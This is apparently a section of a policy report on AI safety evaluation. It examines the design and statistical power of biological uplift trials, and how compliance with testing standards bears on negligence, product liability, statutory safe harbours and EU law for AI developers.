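The choice of participants affects how much uplift a trial measures. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds refer to people with a basic technical background, so a trial with complete beginners could understate the risk the thresholds describe. In Active Site's trial, participants with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from AI in the cell-culture task, but few participants had much experience, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

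Paid volunteers may also be less determined than an attacker. Of the 153 participants, 25 quit or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures in the main analysis. Among those who stayed, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. Those who stayed probably resemble a real attacker more closely, but if access to AI influenced who quit, counting only them could make the two groups no longer comparable.

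A time limit can distort the result in either direction. The AI group was further along when the eight weeks ended, but another month might equally have let it complete more tasks or let the internet group catch up.

People may also get less out of a model than it can offer. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than novices did using them, for example scoring about 49% on a molecular biology test compared with the novices' 25%. A trial with inexperienced users measures the help they get today, which could be well below what a practised user would get from the same model.

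Harmless stand-in tasks also omit parts of a real attack. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to find the equipment and join the steps together, and both make success less likely. But the participants could not ask another person for help, which a member of an organised group could do.

Trials also differ in their comparison groups. Active Site's trial measured what AI adds in total, while Reflection's compared a new model with an existing one. A trial could measure both with three groups: one using the internet alone, one using an existing model and one using the new model. It would need at least 50% more participants than a two-group trial.

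### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of beginners succeed with ordinary tools and a new model raises that to 10%. Among 100 groups of would-be attackers, five more would succeed, which could be catastrophic. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

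*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, detecting small effects requires very large groups.

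| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 50% | 70% | About 90 |

Active Site's researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect the difference. But the tasks were far harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which corresponds to a rise to about 12%.

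A trial with 430 people in each group would be expensive and slow. Active Site's participants each had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. For 860 people, that comes to about 134,000 hours, or $4 million in wages at an assumed $30 an hour, not counting the laboratory, materials or staff. Active Site fitted 153 people into its laboratory by running morning and afternoon shifts. With the same capacity, 860 people would need six rounds of eight weeks, or most of a year.

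Developers replace their models faster than a full laboratory trial can be run and reported. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the Active Site trial was still running, and the results came out about six months after the final session. A standard that required such a trial before every release would delay each new model by a year or more. If the standard allowed release before the trial was finished, the trial would mostly produce information about a model that people had stopped using.

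A finding of "no significant uplift" from a study of ten people is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because a study that small would usually find no significant effect even if the model were dangerous. If a standard accepted such results, a developer could pass by running the smallest trial allowed. A better rule would make the developer state beforehand the smallest uplift that would matter, and then show that the data rule it out. If the model gives no real help and 5% of people succeed with or without it, a trial needs about 235 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five percentage points, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. That is more than three times the size of Active Site's groups, but the rule would give developers a reason to recruit more people instead of fewer.

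### Can cheaper tests stand in?

Developers already rely on substitutes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design checks on its own results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another automated test, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. Evaluators can run tests like these on every new model within days.

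Such tests come closer to laboratory work than a quiz does, and they would have detected some of the problems at Active Site, such as bad advice on cloning. Like other benchmarks, though, they don't test beginners, so a high score doesn't establish uplift. A low score doesn't rule it out either, because a novice working with a model can occasionally beat the model alone, as Zhang and colleagues found on one difficult exam.

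Researchers can also get more out of each trial by recording how far every participant progressed, not just whether they finished. This measure showed a fairly consistent advantage for Active Site's AI group when the completion rate showed none. But someone who gets two steps further has still not made a virus. Old transcripts also let Rodriguez and colleagues compare newer models' advice with the advice that had misled participants in 2025, at a small fraction of the cost of another eight weeks in the laboratory.

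*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on uplift trials and documents some practical remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks and version-controlled systems for running the tests. If trials used the same tasks under recorded conditions, researchers could combine the results of small trials or track changes across model generations. However, developers with access to the tasks could train their models on them, so an independent party would have to keep part of the library private.

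Companies could also share the cost of a large trial. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, which made the trial realistic but meant its results couldn't be used to judge any one model. A joint trial every year or two could establish how automated scores relate to what beginners achieve in a laboratory, and developers could then use the automated tests for individual releases. The relationship would need regular checking because it might change as models improve or people get better at using them.

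On present evidence, a standard could specify how to run and report an uplift trial, including advance registration, blinded scoring, both groups' success rates and the smallest effect the trial could have detected. Medicine already has a reporting checklist for such trials, called CONSORT, which Active Site followed. A pass mark of a few percentage points would be much harder to justify, since no published trial has come close to the size needed to check it. Until one does, a standard could reasonably require stronger safeguards after a worrying result on a cheap test, but it would be hard to justify removing safeguards because a small trial found no significant uplift.

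## Does following a standard protect a developer in court?

If a developer runs every test that a standard recommends and someone still uses its model to do harm, the developer can cite the standard in court as evidence that it was careful. Most American courts will consider this evidence, but they rarely treat compliance as a complete defence, and a jury may decide that the standard was too lax. Victims can also cite the standard against a developer that fell short of it.

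### Where a standard enters a negligence claim

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, that they suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A standard is mainly relevant to whether the developer breached its duty.

Acting in good faith isn't enough to defeat a negligence claim. *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a set of teaching materials from Open Casebook, begins with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. A landowner stacked hay near a neighbour's cottages and decided to "chance it" despite repeated warnings over five weeks that the hay might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyer argued that the court should ask only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, but the judges asked what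 a person of ordinary prudence would have done. An AI developer likewise can't defend a weak test by saying that its staff sincerely thought it was good enough. It needs evidence of what careful companies do, and a published standard is a convenient source.

Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, uses a hotel swimming pool to explain how much weight a standard carries. If the law requires a fence and a child drowns in an unfenced pool, most states automatically treat the hotel as negligent. The jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death. If a private safety body only recommends a fence, the jury weighs that recommendation with the rest of the evidence and may decide that the hotel acted reasonably without one.

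The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law that judges often follow, treats both private standards and government agencies' recommendations as a form of custom. A jury would therefore consider a NIST guideline in much the same way as an ISO standard. But if a legislature writes a private standard into law, breaking it can count as negligence in itself.

Under the Restatement, which Open Casebook quotes, following custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". New Mexico's model jury instructions, published by NMOneSource, apply the same rule to industry standards. Kritchevsky explains that some courts once treated compliance with custom as a complete defence, while others refused to consider custom. Modern courts do neither. Compliance isn't decisive partly because self-interest can lead people to take too few precautions. If Google,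 OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a testing standard, a jury might well suspect that it required too few precautions for that reason.

Industry custom can also count against a defendant who doesn't follow it. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, a New York case from 1982, a tenant was badly cut when his glass bathtub door shattered as he slid it open. He showed that safety glass had been commonly used in these doors since the 1950s, and that safety organisations and federal publications had warned against ordinary glass. The state's highest court held that this was enough for a jury to find the landlord negligent. It still ordered a new trial, because the jury had also heard about a statute that didn't cover old doors.

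The court added that the practice didn't have to be universal and that the jury still had to decide whether it was reasonable. A developer could face the same argument if it kept selling an old model after better safeguards had become cheap and common, even if the model was acceptable when it came out.

### When the usual practice is too lax

The best-known case on whether an industry can set its own standard of care is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale. The tugs had no adequate radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that should have sent them to shelter. Judge Learned Hand upheld a ruling that the tugs shared responsibility for the losses.

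Hand decided that the tug owners were not excused just because radios were not yet in general use in their business, since a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

Hand found that there was "no custom at all", although lawyers often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. One line equipped its tugs with radios while the others relied on their crews, so he could conclude that those who thought a radio necessary "were right, and the others too slack". This narrower ruling may worry AI developers more, because a precaution could become part of reasonable care even when only one company takes it. The burden of the precaution also matters. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, whereas a laboratory trial with 860 people would take most of a year. A court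 would have more reason to expect every developer to run an automated test that takes a few days than to run such a trial.

Hand later suggested a way to decide such questions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge. Under what lawyers call the Hand formula, a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the expected harm it would prevent:

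*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of harm without it and with it, and *L* is the loss. If a test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the expected saving is (0.001 − 0.0005) × $10 billion, or $5 million. Because that is more than the test costs, skipping it is negligent under the formula, even if no other developer runs it and no standard includes it.

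The formula can require much more than a standard's minimum because the possible losses are so large. The fictional Heron model had to withstand 300 hours of attempts to get past its safeguards, and critics objected that a patient attacker might spend 3,000. At an assumed $200 an hour, the extra 2,700 hours would cost $540,000. That would be worth spending if it lowered the probability of a $10 billion loss by at least 1 in 18,500.

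But nobody knows the probabilities. If the $2 million test only cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the expected saving would be $500,000, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Trials of biological uplift so far are much too imprecise to distinguish these two cases. A jury without reliable numbers may give more weight to what a recognised standard recommends, which is a good legal reason for a developer to follow one.

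A careless developer can also avoid liability if the victim can't prove causation. The victim normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. In the first example, the $2 million test would have prevented half of the disasters, so the chance that it would have stopped any particular one is exactly 50%, which falls just short. The victim would need to show something more specific, such as that the attacker used a jailbreak the test would have found.

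### Defective products

Victims can avoid proving carelessness by arguing that the model was a defective product. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it "has exercised all possible care". In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc expects this law to cover AI but acknowledges that courts have not settled the question.

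A common test for a defective design compares the product's dangers with the cost and inconvenience of making it safer. The victim of an AI-assisted attack might argue, for example, that the developer could have released the same model with a better filter for dangerous requests. Most states would let the developer tell the jury that its safeguards met the industry standard, but Pennsylvania would not, as Justice Mundy (2023) explained in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*.

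Michael Sullivan was working on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed and he fell through. He argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that most manufacturers used such pins and that the scaffold met both ANSI standards and federal workplace safety rules. The trial judge excluded this evidence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product, and the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, a lawyer covered its certification stickers first. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

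An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2021, and the state's Supreme Court did the same in December 2023. Mundy reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, so evidence of compliance could distract jurors into asking whether the manufacturer had behaved reasonably. A whole industry can also share a defective design. Werner had argued that without such evidence jurors must rely on the parties' paid experts or guess how a manufacturer should balance safety, feasibility and cost. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) described Mundy's opinion as a three-justice plurality, which is weaker precedent than a majority opinion.

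The two sides disagreed about how unusual Pennsylvania was in excluding evidence of compliance with standards. Werner counted at least 45 states that admit such evidence, while Sullivan counted 14 other states whose highest courts had allowed it in certain circumstances. Both counts could be right, since many states' highest courts may never have ruled on the question. *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, an article from the law firm Faegre Drinker, found only one other state with the same rule.

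Mundy's distinction between product and conduct matters for AI even in states that admit evidence of compliance, because many AI standards cover conduct. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it has little bearing on whether a particular model was defective. A report that the model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests under a standard test describes the product itself. A group of defence lawyers similarly argued in *Sullivan* that comparing a finished product with a standard gives direct evidence of its condition. That argument would be strongest for an AI developer if the standard set a passing threshold, which most AI guidelines still lack.

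The law gives little support to Fryc's claim that following widely adopted standards can be decisive in most strict liability cases over AI. Under the newer *Restatement (Third)* rules on product liability, a jury can find a product defective even if it complied with a binding safety regulation. Following a voluntary standard is unlikely to protect a developer more than complying with a regulation would.

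A product can also be defective because the seller didn't give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. Testing makes this kind of defect easier to prove, since a developer can't easily call a danger unforeseeable if its own evaluation found it. But warnings help only people who would act on them. A warning might protect someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice, but it wouldn't help against a biological attack, because the attacker would ignore it and the victims would never see it.

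### Punitive damages

Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Compliance with a standard can help here as evidence of good faith, and Fryc finds that courts have generally looked on it favourably. There are exceptions:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons.
- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company followed them but knew about a remaining risk, and neither warned people nor fixed it.
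- In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer followed them while knowingly endangering people.

Frontier developers test their models so often that they are likely to know a lot about the remaining risks. If a red team reported a serious weakness that the standard does not cover, and managers released the model anyway to keep up with a rival, the case would look much like *Flax*, and compliance would probably not protect the company from punitive damages.

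### How a standard can add to liability

A detailed standard makes a victim's case easier to present, because the victim's lawyer can go through the standard line by line and ask which steps the developer skipped. Without a standard, the victim has to pay experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, and the developer's experts will disagree.

A standard can be used as evidence in court even if it is called a guideline. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, which Fryc quotes, a federal court held that advisory guidelines are admissible on the standard of care, although not conclusive. The wording still affects whether a developer has complied. NIST's draft AI 800-2 only encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for each question, so a company that considered this and had a good reason to decline would have followed the advice. If a standards body required publication,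 the same decision would breach the standard.

A developer can't avoid liability by refusing to adopt the standard. In *Trimarco*, the practice of using safety glass could count against a landlord who had never promised to follow it, because it was well enough established that someone in the business would either know about it or be negligent in not knowing. If the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publishes a testing standard that becomes common, victims could cite it against Meta or xAI even if neither company joins.

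Test records can help both AI developers and people harmed by their systems. Those people often can't tell what went wrong, or even that AI was involved. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) concluded that information from accountability measures, such as audits and evaluations, can help them understand the cause and decide whether to sue. It noted that developers can also learn which procedures are defensible.

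Heron's developer would have both kinds of evidence in its files. The first red team's success showed that Heron's safeguards could fail, but the company delayed the release and strengthened them. A jury would probably see this as reasonable care. If the company had released Heron after the first result, the red team's report would be the most damaging document in the case.

Some lawyers might advise a company not to run tests that could reveal dangers in its system. Negligence law discourages this, because failing to run a test that a reasonable company would run is itself a breach of the duty of care. A published standard discourages it further by making a skipped test easy to identify. Companies still have an incentive to avoid new kinds of test that no standard recommends and no competitor has tried.

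The Future Society, a non-profit, warned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to evade liability. Because compliance with a standard isn't conclusive in court, a victim can still show that the audit was superficial, which limits what the company can gain.

A developer also takes a legal risk if it falsely claims to have followed a standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has acted against deceptive claims about algorithms, including a 2015 case against the sellers of apps that supposedly detected melanoma from phone pictures of moles. That case was about what a product could do, but similar reasoning could apply to a developer that advertised its model as tested to a standard after skipping part of the test. A developer can avoid this risk by describing its testing accurately. The risk is greatest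 when the standard is vague, because marketing staff may claim compliance when engineers would not.

### Are developers already in breach?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force and that many frontier developers appear to be in breach of a duty of care. The paper starts from *The T. J. Hooper* and the principle that courts judge conduct by what is reasonable, even when that differs from common practice. It then turns to NIST's guidance on generative AI, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. The guidance suggests devising a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

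Leading developers have acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic, and in the 2023 White House commitments they agreed to work on shared standards, such as NIST's framework. Yet many of them did not appear to have a plan to halt. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that resulted from not having one.

Courts accept voluntary guidance as evidence, so a voluntary standard can have legal consequences. A company that has publicly warned of a catastrophe will also struggle to argue that such a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

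The argument that this evidence proves a breach is weaker. NIST lets organisations apply its framework as suits their needs, and the plan to halt is only one suggested action. A jury that heard about it could still decide that a company had reasonably controlled the risk in another way. Kierans and colleagues also describe the lack of a radio in *Hooper* as common practice, although Hand found no custom and relied partly on the one line that had radios. By Hand's reasoning, a plaintiff would have a stronger case if a rival developer already had a working plan to halt.

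Even after proving breach, the victim would have to show that a plan would have prevented the harm. A plan would not have prevented it if the company would still have judged the model safe enough to release.

Their evidence that developers lacked such plans dates from 2024, and many companies have published or updated safety frameworks since. Future plaintiffs may therefore find it more useful to accuse a developer of ignoring its own framework, which jurors can recognize without understanding AI.

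Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation lowers liability. They cite evidence from other industries, including a nuclear security study, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can significantly reduce liability. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it acted on what it found, but better records would weaken the defense of a company that knew about a danger and did nothing, as in *Flax*.

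### The AI cases

Intellectual property disputes dominated litigation over AI, according to participants at an October 2024 RAND panel (Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). The participants also discussed injury cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2024 suit in a federal court in Florida. The plaintiff alleged that a chatbot failed to intervene or give warnings when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, with tragic consequences. The claims included negligence, strict product liability and violation of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

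Complying with a standard helps a developer only against claims about the risks that the standard covers. The US government's testing centre focuses on national security risks, whereas *Garcia* and the other chatbot suits that Fryc mentions involve consumer products. A biosecurity standard would be almost irrelevant in such a case, because a developer could have excellent evidence about pathogen risks without ever having tested how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

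Evaluation standards would matter more in the cases that the RAND panel expected next. Victims of hacking have traditionally sued the company that lost their data, but panellists thought that future victims might instead sue the developer of an AI system that the hackers had used. They also expected courts to ask developers to do more to prevent foreseeable misuse, including studying a model's likely effects before release and monitoring its use afterwards. The panellists worried that judges often lack the expertise to evaluate complex AI systems. Such judges might welcome a published standard as a measure of adequate testing. But the scaffold case suggests that the same test report might help a developer in one state and be inadmissible in another.

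Fryc writes that courts are already using NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care, but cites no AI case in which a court did so. The article cites two negligence decisions, the 2012 cruise line case and a 2000 case against a school district. Based on these decisions, courts would probably admit an AI evaluation standard as evidence, but it is unclear how much weight a jury would give it. A good plaintiff's lawyer would ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested, how hard the testers had tried to draw out its abilities, and whether a study with ten participants could have detected the danger.

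## What protection do statutes and insurers give for compliance?

Courts decide how much weight a safety standard deserves after an injury, but legislatures can decide in advance. Several American states have considered laws that reward AI companies for following a standard. The protection these laws offer varies widely. Some protect a company only against the state's attorney general, who can fine it, and not against lawsuits by people its product has injured.

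An affirmative defence lets a company defeat a claim by proving certain facts, even if the other side has proved its case. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company was careful, or its product safe, until someone proves otherwise. Immunity bars the claim altogether. A duty to disclose gives no protection, since the company only has to state which standards it follows.

| Design | Example | What the company must do | Whose claims it affects |
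|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | Texas's AI act | Find its own violation by a listed method | The attorney general's |
| Rebuttable presumption | Maryland House Bill 712 | Take specified steps, such as testing | Injured people's and the attorney general's |
| Immunity | Illinois Senate Bill 3444 | Publish safety documents and avoid intentional or reckless harm | Anyone's, for "critical harms" |
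| Duty to disclose | California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | State how it uses recognised standards | None |

### The laws that passed

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system that intentionally encourages suicide. A company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following state agencies' guidelines. The protection also covers violations found through an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

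The act mainly rewards companies for looking for problems. Under its wording, substantial compliance with NIST's guidance is not enough by itself to qualify for the defence, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises the defence as if it were. A company that followed the guidance but first heard of a violation from the attorney general would not qualify. If a company's red team found the violation, the company would qualify even without following NIST.

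The protection also has limited value. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and the penalty for one that can't be fixed is at most $200,000. Victims can't sue under the act, and its defence applies only to the attorney general's actions under the same section. Someone hurt by a chatbot could still sue for negligence or a defective product, although a developer might argue that the act's odd reference to private suits under "this chapter or any other law" protects it from such suits too. The jury in the Pennsylvania scaffold case awarded one injured man $2.5 million, far more than the $200,000 penalty.

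Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that use AI for important decisions to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also gave a company a defence against the attorney general if the company had discovered and cured the violation and otherwise complied with such a framework. But by March 2026 a state working group had proposed a revision that removed every mention of outside standards, according to Fryc. Under that revision, a company that had adopted a framework to gain this defence would have lost that benefit.

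California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and New York's RAISE Act similarly requires them to describe how they "handle" such standards. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law rewards a developer for the standards it lists. The published statement could even add to the developer's legal exposure, since a victim's lawyer can compare the statement with what the company did.

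### Bills aimed at private lawsuits

A defence that covered private suits would be worth much more to developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered one. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* explains that the attorney general would designate private evaluators for three-year terms. A developer they certified would get an affirmative defence against civil suits over harm from its AI. The evaluators would have to be financially independent and report publicly each year.

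Reason, a libertarian think tank, liked the predictability but worried about giving private bodies coercive power. It cited a 2024 federal appeals ruling against FINRA for expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. A developer could also choose the most lenient evaluator. The attorney general could decline to renew that evaluator's designation, but perhaps only after it had certified several generations of models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 without such a defence.

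In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont proposed a safe harbour in product liability suits. Fryc writes that, to qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would cover the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. Companies that only deploy AI would need a risk management framework based on outside standards.

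The term "industry best practices" gives the industry much of the power to decide what earns protection. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Hand refused to let tugboat owners set their own standard of care, but these bills would partly allow the AI industry to set its own.

Maryland's House Bill 712 would also have made developers easier to sue. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes a new right to sue over defective AI systems, with a rebuttable presumption that a system is not defective if the company took the specified steps. The presumption may not help developers much, because a person suing over a defective product normally has to prove the defect anyway. It would matter more if judges told juries about it or required stronger evidence to overcome it.

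Businesses did not think the presumption made up for the new right to sue. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 712* (2026) called the liability "uncertain and expansive". An insurers' trade association also opposed the bill, while the state's trial lawyers supported it with amendments, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records no progress after a hearing on 25 February.

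The Illinois versions, Senate Bills 3502 and 3590, lasted longer. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reported that both were still active in the spring, after a related House bill had stalled. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026), a company deploying an AI system could become liable as its developer if it substantially changed the system. Vermont's H 792 was still pending when Fryc compared the bills.

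### Immunity in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) went furthest in protecting developers that comply. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms, such as large-scale loss of life, if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by EU safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

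A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore be immune. Suppose the company behind the fictional Heron model published a good protocol, but an employee forgot to run one of its tests, and an attacker later used the weakness the test would have found. A jury could call that negligence, but probably not recklessness, so the victims would get nothing from the developer.

OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the bill's bar "very low" and expected the bill to fail. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that by mid-May OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its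 Assignments Committee, where bills that miss a deadline usually go.

In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The reported question was about exemption in general, so people might answer differently about a company that had passed a demanding outside test.

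### Congress

The main federal bill would protect evaluators but not developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a federally licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer adequately controlled catastrophic risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

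If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that had met its obligations under the act and federal guidance could not be held liable for wilful misconduct.

Few firms might accept the work without this protection, because a small evaluator could not pay the damages from a disaster that killed thousands. But an evaluator that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, and its client may prefer a quick, favourable report. In its comments to NTIA, The Future Society opposed putting all the liability on auditors, who may be unable to detect new kinds of risk, but argued that sharing it among auditors, developers and deployers would keep all three diligent. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on licensing, conflict-of-interest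 rules and published reports.

The bill would also block new state obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. That could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, so negligence suits should survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version, and Capitol Releases reported that the sponsors narrowed the bill's effect on state law after seven weeks of feedback. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

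Other proposals would shift liability in different directions, but companies can't yet count on any of them becoming law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would have given developers immunity from some suits over professionals' use of their AI if they published specified technical information. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers to prevent catastrophic risks, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House Democrat's draft proposal to make it easier to sue developers.

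### The European approach

European law gives regulators a larger role in determining which standards bring legal benefits. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, but only for the obligations the standard covers.

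The Commission received the finished General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding, so a company that does not sign has to show compliance another way. It faces the same maximum fine as a signatory, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

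Complying with EU safety rules does not give a developer immunity from claims by injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, tells courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Meeting the requirement does not create the opposite presumption. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. An American developer that agreed to follow the EU's rules could therefore have gained more protection in Illinois, under SB 3444, than it would get in Europe.

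### What older safe harbours achieved

The closest American precedent is Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since 2018, which gives businesses an affirmative defence to tort claims that blame a data breach on poor security. To qualify, a business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 series. If the framework changes, the business has a year to comply with the new version. Unlike the Texas AI act, the Ohio law covers private suits, but its defence doesn't apply to claims for breach of contract.

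Utah passed a similar law in 2021 with a useful exception. A business loses the defence if it knew of the threat that caused the breach and did not act on it within a reasonable time. An AI law with the same exception would deny protection to a developer that ignored a risk its own red team had found, if that risk went on to cause the harm.

There is little evidence on whether these laws worked. Few, if any, published court decisions depend on either defence, and the states do not count how often businesses invoke them. A defence can also affect cases that never reach a judgment, for example if a victim's lawyer settles for less because of it. Nobody has firmly established whether either law reduced breaches. Companies that adopt a framework tend to be those that already take security seriously, so simply comparing them with other companies would exaggerate the law's effect.

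The SAFETY Act of 2002 has a clearer record of use. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their anti-terrorism products failed. A seller submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the evidence that the product works. The basic level of approval caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and rules out punitive damages. A higher level adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application.

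The Department of Homeland Security has approved hundreds of products and services under the SAFETY Act, so companies evidently value the protection. Courts have barely tested it, partly because it applies only when the department determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, went to court to argue that the SAFETY Act barred victims' claims because MGM's security contractor had the higher level of approval. In 2019, before any court had ruled on that argument, MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million.

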